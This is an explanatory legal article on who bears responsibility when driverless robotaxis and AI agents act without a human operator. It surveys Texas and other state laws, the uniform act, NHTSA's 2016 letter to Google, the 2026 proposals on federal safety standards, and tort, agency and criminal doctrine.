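# Who is legally responsible when an AI system acts without a human operator

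## What does it mean to be legally responsible when no human is operating the machine?

Most laws about dangerous machines assume that a person runs them. A traffic code tells the driver to stop at a red light and to stay at the scene of a crash, and police, courts and insurers look for that driver when something goes wrong. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving, at least under stated conditions. Companies use these systems to run robotaxis, which *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026) defines as motor vehicles without human drivers that paying customers can summon on demand. The leading US company provides more than 400,000 trips a week. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and choose their own actions with little or no human direction, raise the same difficulty when they buy goods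 or send messages. Legislatures, regulators and courts must decide who holds the duties that used to fall on a human operator, whom to sanction for a breach and who pays for the harm.

Suppose that an empty robotaxi, on its way to collect a passenger, enters an intersection after the light has turned red and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. No one is in the car and no one is steering it from a distance. One company developed the ADS and also runs the fleet, which makes it both the developer (the one who builds an AI system) and the deployer (the one who puts it to use). A carmaker built the vehicle. Electrek's *A Waymo robotaxi hit a cyclist in San Francisco* (2024) reports a real collision of this general kind. The imagined crash raises five legal questions:

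- Who broke the traffic rule?
- Who receives the citation?
- Who pays the cyclist?
- Who must correct the design?
- Did anyone commit a crime?

When a human drives a car, the driver bears nearly all the legal responsibility for how it is driven. A driver who runs a red light gets the ticket, owes the damages (usually paid through an insurer) and may be prosecuted. The driver is also the operator, the person with the legal duties of running the machine. Without a human driver, these responsibilities can fall on different parties.

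### One crash, several answers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) makes an automated driving system (ADS) the legal operator of a vehicle while the system is running, including for judging compliance with traffic law. The law therefore treats the software as having broken any traffic rule the vehicle violates during that time. Under the next subsection, however, any citation goes to the company that holds the state's authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially or, where no authorization applies, to the vehicle's owner.

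Neither provision requires anyone to pay the cyclist's hospital bill. The statute requires liability insurance at the level that already applies to vehicles of the same type and use, but its section on operators contains no rule about damages. To address a design problem, the state's motor vehicle department can notify the authorization holder that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public. The holder must then correct the problem and certify how it did so, for example by describing adjustments to the ADS, or lose the authorization or accept restrictions on it. A holder that licensed its software from another firm must certify a repair that it cannot write itself. The statute also creates a crime, but it covers only running a commercial driverless service without the authorization or without giving the state a plan for emergency crews. A company that has met both requirements does not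 commit that offense, regardless of what its car does at the light.

Even within Texas, the meaning of "operator" varies. *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation*, a TxDMV handout for police, describes the operator as the entity or person who causes the ADS to engage. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page requires "the operator" to hold an authorization, and only a person or company can apply for one. The ADS is therefore a deemed operator, meaning a person or thing that a statute or regulator says to treat as the operator, whatever the word ordinarily means. US federal regulators took a similar step in a 2016 letter about vehicle safety standards. Being deemed the operator determines, at most, who broke the traffic rule.

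Legal responsibility was divided in much the same way after a crash in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that on October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned under it. The victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators also fined Cruise for being less than truthful about what had happened, a wrong that people committed after the crash. Neither payment was a traffic ticket. According to Electrek, California police could at that time ticket only humans for moving violations, a rule the state has since changed.

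### When a human still has to watch the road

In many cars with automated features, a human still has a job to do that the law can take into account. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains them in plain terms. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the human supervises throughout. At level 3 the system drives, but the human must take over on request. At level 4 no human driver is needed within a limited service area, and at level 5 none is needed anywhere. The robotaxi that hit the cyclist is a level 4 vehicle.

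Two aspects of the scale matter for responsibility. A level applies to whichever feature is running, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and at a higher level on another. The levels also describe the role that the design expects of the human, whatever the human actually does. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), for example, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, is still the driver, though a negligent one. On the SAE chart, reproduced by the public education group PAVE (2026), someone in the driver's seat of a car running at level 4 is not driving.

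Legislatures may adopt or ignore this engineering vocabulary, and Texas adopted it by reference. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* warns that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech, so a passenger who isn't driving according to the chart could in principle still count as a driver under some statute. This problem doesn't arise when a robotaxi is empty.

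### From the machine to a company

Software cannot pay a citation, so someone else must. The law gives rights and duties to legal persons, which are humans and entities such as companies that can own property, sue and be sued. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI systems as property, with no rights or duties and so no direct liability. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it. Proposals for "electronic persons" would change this by giving AI systems duties of their own, such as the duty to pay for damage.

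For now, the law must use attribution to hold a person or company responsible for what a machine does. Attribution is the rule by which an act of a machine, employee or agent counts as the act of someone else. Companies depend on it because they can act only through people. Texas's citation rule applies it to software. When an automated driving system runs a red light, the authorization holder becomes the responsible party, meaning the human or company that must answer for a breach by receiving the citation, paying the damages or losing the permit.

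Attribution is harder for AI agents that act online, because one agent may hand a task to another, and agents have no equivalent of a license plate to show whom they act for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what a court would have to establish about every such act: which legal person the agent acts for, whether that person had authority for the act (including any authority one AI agent delegated to another), whether the person had legal capacity, and which rights and obligations follow.

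### Ways to make someone pay

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on liability for self-driving cars, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, so the cyclist sues under state law. The traditional claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that she suffered damage. This is routine against a driver who was looking at a phone. Against the robotaxi company, she has to find an earlier careless act, such as an engineer releasing an update without testing it on half-hidden traffic lights or a technician skipping a camera calibration.

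Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. It focuses on how the product performed rather than on what people did, and it can bring in new defendants. McGraw Hill's *Who Is Liable in a Waymo Crash?* (2026) lists maintenance mistakes, defective components from outside suppliers and another motorist's bad driving among the possible causes of a robotaxi crash, and a different party could be liable for each.

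Under strict liability, the liable party pays whether or not it was careless. If the ADS misread the signal because of a freak reflection that no reasonable test would have caught, a negligence claim would probably fail, but the company would still pay under strict liability. Product liability is often formally strict, but when the complaint is about a design, many US courts ask something close to whether the design was reasonable.

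The remaining route is an employer's liability for its employees. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). If a human taxi driver on shift had run the light, the taxi company would owe the cyclist damages even if it had hired, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. It seems natural to put the robotaxi in the driver's place. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to use the principle of employer liability to impose strict liability for harm done by AI.

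Employer liability is hard to apply to software, O'Keefe points out, because it depends on a wrong by the employee, and a wrong requires a duty, which software does not have. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, writes that the common law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. A user whose program malfunctions in unforeseen ways therefore lacks the defense an employer has when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. But an instrument also commits no wrong for which its owner could be liable, so the cyclist must prove carelessness by the company itself or a defect in the product, unless a strict liability rule covers the case. One form of carelessness recognized in employment is negligent supervision. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) includes in this a failure to train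 or oversee the one who caused the harm. A court could apply the same test to a company that ignored weeks of reports about how its cars behaved at red lights.

States set insurance minimums so that whoever is liable can pay, and these minimums differ widely. According to the July 2026 table in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) from IIHS, which insurers fund, California requires at least $5 million of coverage for deployed driverless cars, while Arizona requires only what it does for ordinary cars.

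### Fixing the design and finding a crime

Compensating one cyclist does not by itself change the software in the rest of the fleet. In the United States, the federal regulator can investigate a vehicle and pressure its manufacturer into a recall, and Walker Smith and Wansley observe that the agency finds this easier than writing new rules. It usually acts after vehicles are on the road, because US manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, whereas European authorities check compliance before sale. A manufacturer may therefore have to correct the design even if it received no citation and has not yet paid the cyclist.

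Criminal law is the hardest to apply here. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) sets out provisions of the Model Penal Code, a template for many state codes. Under the Code, guilt requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something one could have done, and normally a culpable state of mind (purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence). A prosecutor in the robotaxi case would have to look for a human who, for example, knew that the cars were running red lights and kept them on the road. To charge the company, the prosecutor could again use attribution, through a doctrine described in *Operational Agency* that treats the intent of high-level officials as the company's own.

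### Two meanings of agency

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "agent", which can mean either an actor, someone who does things and can have duties about them, or a representative. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for them and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. Such an agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that binds the principal. A person can be an actor without being a representative, as when they run a red light on a private errand. Conversely, DeMott notes that a minor can serve as a representative and commit an adult principal to a deal that would not bind the minor.

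Computer scientists use the word "agent" in yet another way. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard textbook, in which a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. That definition involves neither consent nor a principal. An "AI agent" is an agent in this sense, and the name alone does not make it a representative in law. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law.

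Whether software itself could owe legal duties is a more open question. O'Keefe et al. coin the term "legal actor" for an entity that the law treats as taking its own actions and owing duties, with or without rights. They argue that if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though we now blame the stabber and not the knife. They would still hold developers and users accountable. One objection is that duties often depend on intentions, which software may lack. O'Keefe et al. reply that an intention is at least largely a disposition to pursue an end, which a machine could have without any inner experience. The objection matters little for running a red light, since a violation usually depends only on whether the vehicle stopped.

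A more modest alternative is to say that software "broke the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach and thinks it will work less well as AI agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It works well at an intersection, where the ADS does what human drivers do. But on O'Keefe's account, the software commits no real wrong under this approach, so the rule on employers has nothing to apply to. If the law did place the duty to stop on the ADS itself, the cyclist could claim that the software breached its own duty and that the company is responsible for the breach, as an employer would be.

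## What did US federal regulators decide when they called software the driver?

On February 4, 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Google that it would treat the software in the company's planned self-driving car as the driver when applying certain federal safety standards. NHTSA accepted much of the reading of "driver" that Google had asked for, but Google still could not have certified the car it had described. Press coverage, including the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016), focused on the idea that a driver need not be human. Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards, IndustryWeek reported.

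### What Google asked

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA writes the more than 60 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency checks it afterward by buying and testing new cars. Many of the standards specify where a switch, mirror or warning light must be in relation to the driver, and the regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system."

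Google's design had no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The company feared that passengers with controls in reach would override the software and make the ride less safe. NHTSA (2016) replied that this design choice had created the legal uncertainty, even if automation had prompted the choice. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, with its wheel and pedals still in place, does not face the same problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* confirmed in 2018 that the standards do not stop anyone from selling or using driving software in a car with a traditional cabin. But nobody can sit behind the steering wheel of a car that has none, so Google needed to know who or what counted as the driver. It proposed three readings:

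- "Driver" has no meaning for such a car, so provisions that mention a driver do not apply.
- "Driver" and "operator" mean the ADS, which Google called the Self-Driving System.
- The "driver's position" means the left front seat, whether or not the person in it can control the car.

Google applied whichever of these suited each provision. For example, the software would count as the driver when working the turn signals, while the warning lights would face a human in the left front seat.

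### Why NHTSA named the software

NHTSA reasoned that no one in Google's car could meet the definition of driver, because even a passenger who found the steering mechanism and sat directly behind it would be unable to drive. If no occupant can drive, the agency concluded, the better candidate is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving." In Google's car that was the automated driving system (ADS), which NHTSA also classed as an item of motor vehicle equipment.

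Calling software the driver strains the regulation's definition, which describes a seated occupant. NHTSA seems to have recognized this, since it promised to consider a new rule updating the definition. It also explained that an interpretation may clarify a regulation but may not change its substance or contradict its clear language.

The same reasoning ruled out the person in the left front seat as the driver, because that person could not steer either. NHTSA made an exception for provisions that use "driver" only to identify a side of the car. The driver's side is customarily the left, so Google could put the tire information placard on the left door pillar and treat the left as the driver's side in a crash test. Google also suggested that provisions about drivers did not apply to its car. NHTSA acknowledged that some of them might be unnecessary in such a car but found that Google had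 not shown this.

### Why the car still did not comply

Regulators decided that any requirement for the driver to be able to see or do something applied to the software, but they left open whether the car met the requirement and how anyone could tell.

The clearest example of the difficulty is the brake standard, No. 135, which says that the service brakes, the ones that slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control." NHTSA again accepted the ADS as the driver, and it understood Google's claim that the software could stop the car electronically. But it noted that the ADS has neither feet nor hands. A car without a foot control does not comply with the standard, and could be allowed only through a new rule or an exemption.

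Google came closer to complying with the lighting standard, No. 108. NHTSA agreed that the ADS was the "operator" of the turn signals and that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. The lighting standard requires turn signals to cancel themselves when the steering wheel rotates. Google's signals canceled according to the position of the steering rack, the part that a steering wheel would normally move, and NHTSA thought this consistent with the rule's intent. But the same provision also requires a manual control that can cancel the signal, and another requires a headlamp switch worked by a movement of the "driver's hand or foot," so the design again failed to meet the standard as worded.

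The controls standard, No. 101, raised a different obstacle because it requires controls that the driver can operate and warning lights that the driver can see. NHTSA agreed that the driver in both cases could be the ADS, but it had no test for whether a warning is "visible" to software that receives it as an electronic signal. The agency also said that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car to a standard unless NHTSA could check the result. The rear visibility standard raised the same problem, because its test procedure measures from the position of the driver's eyes.

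Google could meet a few of the requirements. The rule on brake wear, for instance, lets a manufacturer either warn the driver or provide a way to inspect the brake linings from outside the car, and Google could certify under the second option. For the rest, NHTSA suggested exemptions, which are open to manufacturers that can show a level of safety equal to the standard's. In several footnotes, it also suggested that Google reconsider its view that passengers would never need a pedal or a steering wheel.

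### What the letter left undecided

NHTSA interpreted only vehicle safety standards, so its interpretation does not determine who gets the ticket when a driverless car runs a red light, who pays an injured cyclist or whether anyone committed a crime. Those questions fall under traffic codes, tort law and criminal law, which NHTSA does not write. The agency also limited its answers to the facts in Google's letter and warned that new facts could lead it to change or revoke those answers.

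Google remained responsible for the car even though regulators called its software the driver. The automated driving system (ADS) counted as the driver for interpreting the standards, but the manufacturer still had to certify the car and keep it free of safety defects. Because the ADS is also equipment, a fault in its software can be a defect, which is the basis for recalls of driving software.

### Later changes, from policy to rule

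In 2018 the Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent agency, extended the idea beyond Google by announcing that it would interpret "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems. It said it would adapt the formal definitions through public notice and comment where the law requires that. This policy statement did not amend any regulation. It also covered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates interstate trucking, according to CCJ's *FMCSA broadens interpretation of ‘driver’ to more autonomous friendly definition*.

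In December 2020 NHTSA (2020) withdrew part of the letter, the claim that a manufacturer may certify only what the agency can test. The test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that makes precise movements of the steering wheel, so on the 2016 view a car without a steering wheel could not be certified, however well its stability control worked. Some manufacturers had gone on certifying designs that NHTSA could not put through its tests exactly as written, while others had held back.

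NHTSA later called its 2016 position a misreading of the Safety Act. The Act requires vehicles to comply with the standards and manufacturers to take reasonable care when they certify compliance. The test procedures describe how the agency will check compliance, but a manufacturer may rely on other evidence, such as simulations or engineering analysis.

The 2020 notice removed the obstacle that Google had met in the controls standard but not the one in the brake standard, which still required a foot control even though the ADS was the driver. A manufacturer also may not issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. Like the letter it corrected, the notice was an interpretation, so it changed the agency's view of the statute without amending any standard.

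NHTSA amended its occupant protection standards with a final rule on March 30, 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, vehicles without traditional controls must protect occupants as well as current passenger vehicles do, but the standards do not apply to vehicles designed never to carry people. The rule also added the term "manually operated driving controls" to the section of the regulations that defines "driver." The term means a system of controls that an occupant uses for sustained, real-time control of steering, speed or both. The controls must be within an occupant's reach, but the occupant need not be using them at a given moment.

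This gave NHTSA an easier question to answer. An inspector can usually see whether a car has a steering wheel and pedals, but deciding whether software is a driver depends on what "driver" means.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 NHTSA began applying the new term to the standards that had blocked Google. The proposals below concern vehicles that only an ADS can drive.

| Subject | Current requirement | Proposed change | Date proposed |
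|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission (No. 102) | Display of gear positions in the driver's view | No display required | March 2026 |
| Windshield (Nos. 103 and 104) | Systems for defrosting, wiping and washing | Neither standard applies | March 2026 |
| Tire placard (No. 110) | Placard on the driver's side | Placard on the left side of the vehicle | April 2026 |
| Brakes (No. 135) | Foot control for service brakes, hand or foot control for the parking brake | No hand or foot control required | June 2026 |

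NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) argues that a gear display exists to keep a person from shifting by mistake and is not needed when the ADS does the shifting. It reasons similarly about windshields, which matter to a human who has to look through them. These reasons have little to do with who the driver is. The manufacturer would still have to keep the vehicle safe, and NHTSA (2026) warns that failing to clear a blocked sensor could amount to a safety defect. The placard change, in NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), would write into the rule what the agency had already let Google do by custom.

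The brake proposal matters most, because it would remove the foot control requirement that stood in Google's way. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) describes it as covering vehicles built solely to operate with an ADS. In October, NHTSA proposed further equipment specifications for such vehicles, including cyan lights, according to *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026). The agency also plans to revise the standards on mirrors and stability control. The law firm Sidley reports that the mirror rule would set functional requirements for detecting test objects placed behind a vehicle, which would avoid the need to define an eye position for a software driver.

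Of these steps, only the 2022 rule is final. The 2026 changes appear to remain proposals as of early December. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported in September that NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings over the previous year and that the existing standards would stay in force until it completed them. If the agency adopts the proposals, it will have accepted much of what it refused in its letter to Google, namely that certain provisions about drivers do not apply to a car that no human can drive.

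Tesla did not wait, and on September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying that they met every applicable federal standard. The cars lack permanently attached conventional controls, including a brake pedal and a steering wheel. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists among the matters for review how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Google's first reading also treated some standards as inapplicable, but Google asked for permission.

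Zoox, another robotaxi company, took the route that NHTSA had recommended to Google. It petitioned the agency and won approval in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The 2020 notice should help Tesla with tests that require turning a steering wheel, but it does not obviously help with the sentence about a foot control. Tesla's argument is not public. It answered the agency's 21 questions in the autumn, but the published version of its reply contains no information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

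### Driver or equipment: who may regulate the software

Whether driving software is labeled a driver or equipment also affects which government regulates it. The federal government regulates the safety performance of vehicles and their equipment, while states license drivers, write traffic laws and make most of the law on damages and insurance. This division is clear when a human drives, although a federal agency also regulates drivers in interstate trucking. Driving software can fit both categories, and in the same 2016 letter NHTSA called the ADS both the driver and a piece of equipment.

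The Safety Act expressly overrides some state law. Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. This does not affect traffic laws such as speed limits, so a state can require driverless cars to stop at red lights. But a state rule requiring driving software to recognize a half-hidden signal from 100 yards away looks more like an equipment standard, and if NHTSA set a standard on the same point, the state could keep its rule only if the two matched. A state licensing exam for software would be harder to classify, because the state could call it a driving test and a manufacturer could call it a performance standard. The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged in 2018 that such questions were likely and put off answering them.

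States have considerable room to set their own rules for now, because federal law overrides theirs only where a federal standard is in effect. NHTSA asked for comments in December 2020 on a framework for assessing how safely an ADS performs, but the 2026 proposals in the table deal with displays, windshields, placards and brake controls. None of them would set a test of how well the software drives.

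A federal standard on driving performance could also affect lawsuits. Complying with a federal standard does not normally protect a company from a negligence claim, unless the claim would in effect impose a performance standard inconsistent with the federal one. The department cites *Geier v. American Honda*, a 2000 Supreme Court case, for this exception. If NHTSA one day specified how an ADS must respond to traffic signals, the robotaxi company might argue that the cyclist was asking the court for a different rule.

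Congress could draw these lines itself, but the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill on automated vehicles, appears not to have become law. In September, NHTSA still presented its own rulemakings as the way the standards would change. Without a federal statute, each state decides whom its traffic code treats as the driver. Lawsuits are also part of the political dispute over driverless cars. In a July opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars.

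## Whom do US state laws treat as the driver of a driverless car?

The legal driver of a robotaxi can change when it crosses a state line. A map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026), a newsletter on state legislation, shows 26 states allowing full deployment as of April 2026. Their traffic codes are written for a person who holds a license, works the controls and stays with the vehicle. To apply such a code to an empty car, a legislature can treat the software as the driver, or the car's owner, or a company that has agreed to take on the role. If it chooses the software, it also has to decide who gets the ticket, and not every legislature has done so.

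### Software as the driver

Texas has changed its rule on who counts as the operator of a driverless car. Its first law, *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), provided that "the owner of the automated driving system is considered the operator" while the system is running. This was clear for a company that ran its own software in its own cars, but less clear for someone who bought a self-driving car, because a buyer normally owns the car and only licenses the software. The law took its definition of "owner" from the state's vehicle registration rules, which suggests that it meant the owner of the car.

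In 2025 the Texas Legislature amended its law so that "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle" and the ticket goes to the authorization holder or the vehicle's owner. The amended section, the Texas Legislature's *Vehicle Operators* (2026), took effect on September 1, 2025. The 2017 law made the owner the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The current text is broader because it makes the software the operator for purposes "including" that one. It doesn't list the others, so a court may someday have to decide what they are.

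South Dakota's law has the same two parts but states the consequence for the owner more directly. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Automated driving system* (2024), the software is "the driver and operator" for judging compliance with traffic law, and it counts as licensed. It must also satisfy "electronically" any physical act that the law requires of a driver. Such a provision can resolve, for a state's own traffic code, the sort of problem NHTSA had with a federal brake standard that requires the driver to use a foot. The vehicle's failure to obey traffic law "must be imputed to the owner of the vehicle," whom the state may charge and convict.

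The Alabama Legislature's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024) is more cautious. It makes the software the operator only if three conditions all hold:

- The system is running and is "solely responsible for the driving task."
- The system is being "operated and maintained as intended by the manufacturer" of the vehicle.
- The vehicle has not issued a request to intervene, meaning a signal for a human to take over.

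If any of these conditions is not met, the software is no longer deemed the operator, and the section does not name a replacement. It also does not name anyone to receive a citation when the software is the operator. The phrase "unless the context otherwise requires" lets a court set the rule aside where it makes no sense.

### A company that volunteers

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers, judges and legislators, drafts model statutes for the states. Its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) treats an "automated-driving provider" as the driver, rather than the software or the owner. The provider is a company that has volunteered for the role.

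The idea came from an earlier draft by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who later served as the commission's reporter for the act. *Model State Automated Driving Law* (Smith, 2017) treats the software as the exclusive driver, but if the car breaks a traffic rule, a provider that has vouched for the car's safety is liable as a driver or operator would be. Texas and South Dakota use a similar two-step structure but hold other parties responsible. The commission merged the two steps by making the provider itself "the exclusive driver of the vehicle under automated operation."

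A company becomes the driver by making a few filings. It declares itself a provider to the state's motor vehicle agency, and to qualify it must have done at least one of the following: taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, submitted a safety report on the system to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer of vehicles or equipment. It must state, under penalty of perjury, that sufficient evidence shows its system can obey the state's traffic rules. It then designates the vehicles it will be responsible for. Each vehicle's owner, who may be someone else, registers it as usual, but the agency may register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it.

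Vehicle registration also gives companies a reason to volunteer as providers. Without a provider, the owner cannot register the car or use its automation on public roads, and the drafters reason that few people will buy a car they are not allowed to use. An automaker that wants to sell self-driving cars therefore has to become the provider or find another company to do it.

The commission bases its argument for this design on how states control ordinary driving. States license drivers, set rules for them and punish breaches, so a state that wants to control automated driving needs a driver it can regulate in the same way. The car's owner may be an individual with no technical knowledge, while safe operation depends on someone who keeps supplying software updates and support. The drafters believe automated vehicles will be driven "not by individuals or even computers but by companies." The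 Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a two-page summary, adds that the provider need not occupy any particular place in the supply chain, so a developer, a carmaker, a fleet operator or an insurer could qualify.

The provider must take reasonable steps to comply with traffic rules, and it is responsible for any violation that occurs anyway. A provider does not break the law merely by deploying software that can cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. But if a police officer catches one of its cars speeding, the drafters write, the provider "should receive the speeding ticket."

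### Objections to the uniform act

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, liked most of the act but advised states not to adopt it until the commission fixed two problems. CEI's *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* objects that a car rental firm, which neither develops nor manufactures cars, could not qualify as a provider, and concludes that the act would effectively prohibit such firms from running self-driving fleets. That conclusion goes too far, because the act expressly allows the owner and the provider to be different companies. A rental firm could own cars for which the developer is the legal driver, but it could not be the driver itself and would need a developer's consent. CEI also objects that the act, unlike Texas law, does not stop cities from writing their own rules for automated vehicles.

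The act's reliance on volunteers creates a more serious problem for car buyers. A provider can withdraw its designation by giving notice, and the designation also ends if the provider dissolves. The state may then refuse to register the owner's car. The agency can grant a temporary registration for human driving, but that doesn't help if the car has no steering wheel. Smith's 2017 draft partly addressed this problem by requiring a provider that did not own the car to post a guarantee of at least $10,000, which would cover the owner's loss if the state revoked the registration. The uniform act does not require such a guarantee.

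The act also gives the provider every traffic duty of a human driver, including duties that only someone in the car can perform. If a state's law makes the driver responsible for buckling up children, a robotaxi company could be held responsible when a parent forgets. A proposal in England and Wales would instead leave some of these duties with a human "user-in-charge." The act's drafters called the proposal thoughtful but thought it could complicate a clear division between human and automated driving.

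No state appears to have adopted the act in the seven years since the commission approved it. ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021), from a research center at the University of Alabama, analyzed the act section by section for that state, but three years later Alabama passed its own law, which treats the software as the driver instead. The first state to adopt the act would get less from it than later ones, because cars visiting from states without the act would have no provider. The host state would then fall back on its ordinary definition of a driver. The commission warns that under such definitions an occupant, the owner or the manufacturer might face enforcement.

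### Three bills in 2026

Legislators in Iowa, New York and Minnesota introduced bills this year that would have named a driver, a responsible party or both. None became law, and none used the uniform act's concept of a provider.

Iowa already allows driverless cars, but the Iowa Legislature's *Senate Study Bill 3052* (2026) would have changed who is legally responsible for them. Under the bill, the owner would have been "deemed to be operating the vehicle while the automated driving system is engaged" and liable for traffic violations and any injury, death or property damage connected with the vehicle's operation. Southeast Iowa Union (2026) reported that labor unions and trial lawyers supported the House version and the car industry opposed it. In KJAN's *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*, a lobbyist for carmakers objects that the owner would be liable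 for "everything" once the car was in autonomous mode.

The Senate bill advanced as the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2384* (2026), with the same wording. It went onto the calendar as unfinished business on March 19, and FastDemocracy's *SF 2384* (2026) shows no recorded vote. The House bill apparently lost its rule on owners, since its title in LegiList's *HF 2673* (2026) mentions only vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The Intermodal Association of North America's *Iowa 2026* (2026) lists other pending bills that died when the legislature adjourned on May 3, and the driverless-car bills presumably died then too.

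In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her own plan for robotaxi services outside New York City in February, according to Bloomberg's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). In May, legislators proposed a narrower bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 11500*, which would have allowed driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. The software would have been "considered the driver or operator" and treated as licensed, but the vehicle's owner would have been liable for traffic violations and notified of them by mail. The Senate's version entered the Transportation Committee on May 15 and went no further, according to LegiList's *S 10473* (2026). The regular session ended on June 5, according to SRC Law Offices' *2026 New York State Legislative Session Comes to an End* (2026). In September, Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed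 Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, was backing a new group to advocate for self-driving cars in the state.

Minnesota's bill, *H. F. No. 4521* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026), was the most detailed of the three. It would have made the software "considered a driver" when no human driver was present. Any citation "must instead be issued to the authorized operator," the person or company that holds the state permit. The state would have treated software that runs many cars as a single driver when counting violations, so red lights run by ten different cars would all have gone on one record. The bill would also have forbidden any function that makes the car break traffic law, a far stricter rule than the uniform act's, which tolerates crossing a double yellow line in an emergency.

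LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the House bill as dead after its referral to committee. The Senate companion cleared the Transportation Committee on April 7 and went to the Judiciary and Public Safety Committee, the last action recorded in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4618* (2026). A rival bill also stalled, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Minnesota's move to autonomous vehicles stalls in transportation committee*. CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026) reports that the session ended without a law, and that a co-chair of the House transportation committee reads existing Minnesota law as not allowing driverless cars.

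| State or model | Deemed operator | Who gets the citation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017–2025 | Owner of the ADS | The same owner, as operator | ADS running; traffic and motor vehicle laws only |
| Texas, since September 2025 | The ADS | Authorization holder; otherwise the vehicle's owner | ADS running; citation rule covers only cars capable of level 4 or 5 |
| South Dakota | The ADS | Vehicle's owner | ADS running |
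| Alabama | The ADS | No one named in the section | ADS solely responsible; proper use and maintenance; no request to intervene |
| Uniform act (no known adoption) | Automated driving provider | The provider | Provider has declared itself and designated the vehicle |
| Iowa bill (not enacted) | Vehicle's owner | Vehicle's owner | ADS running |
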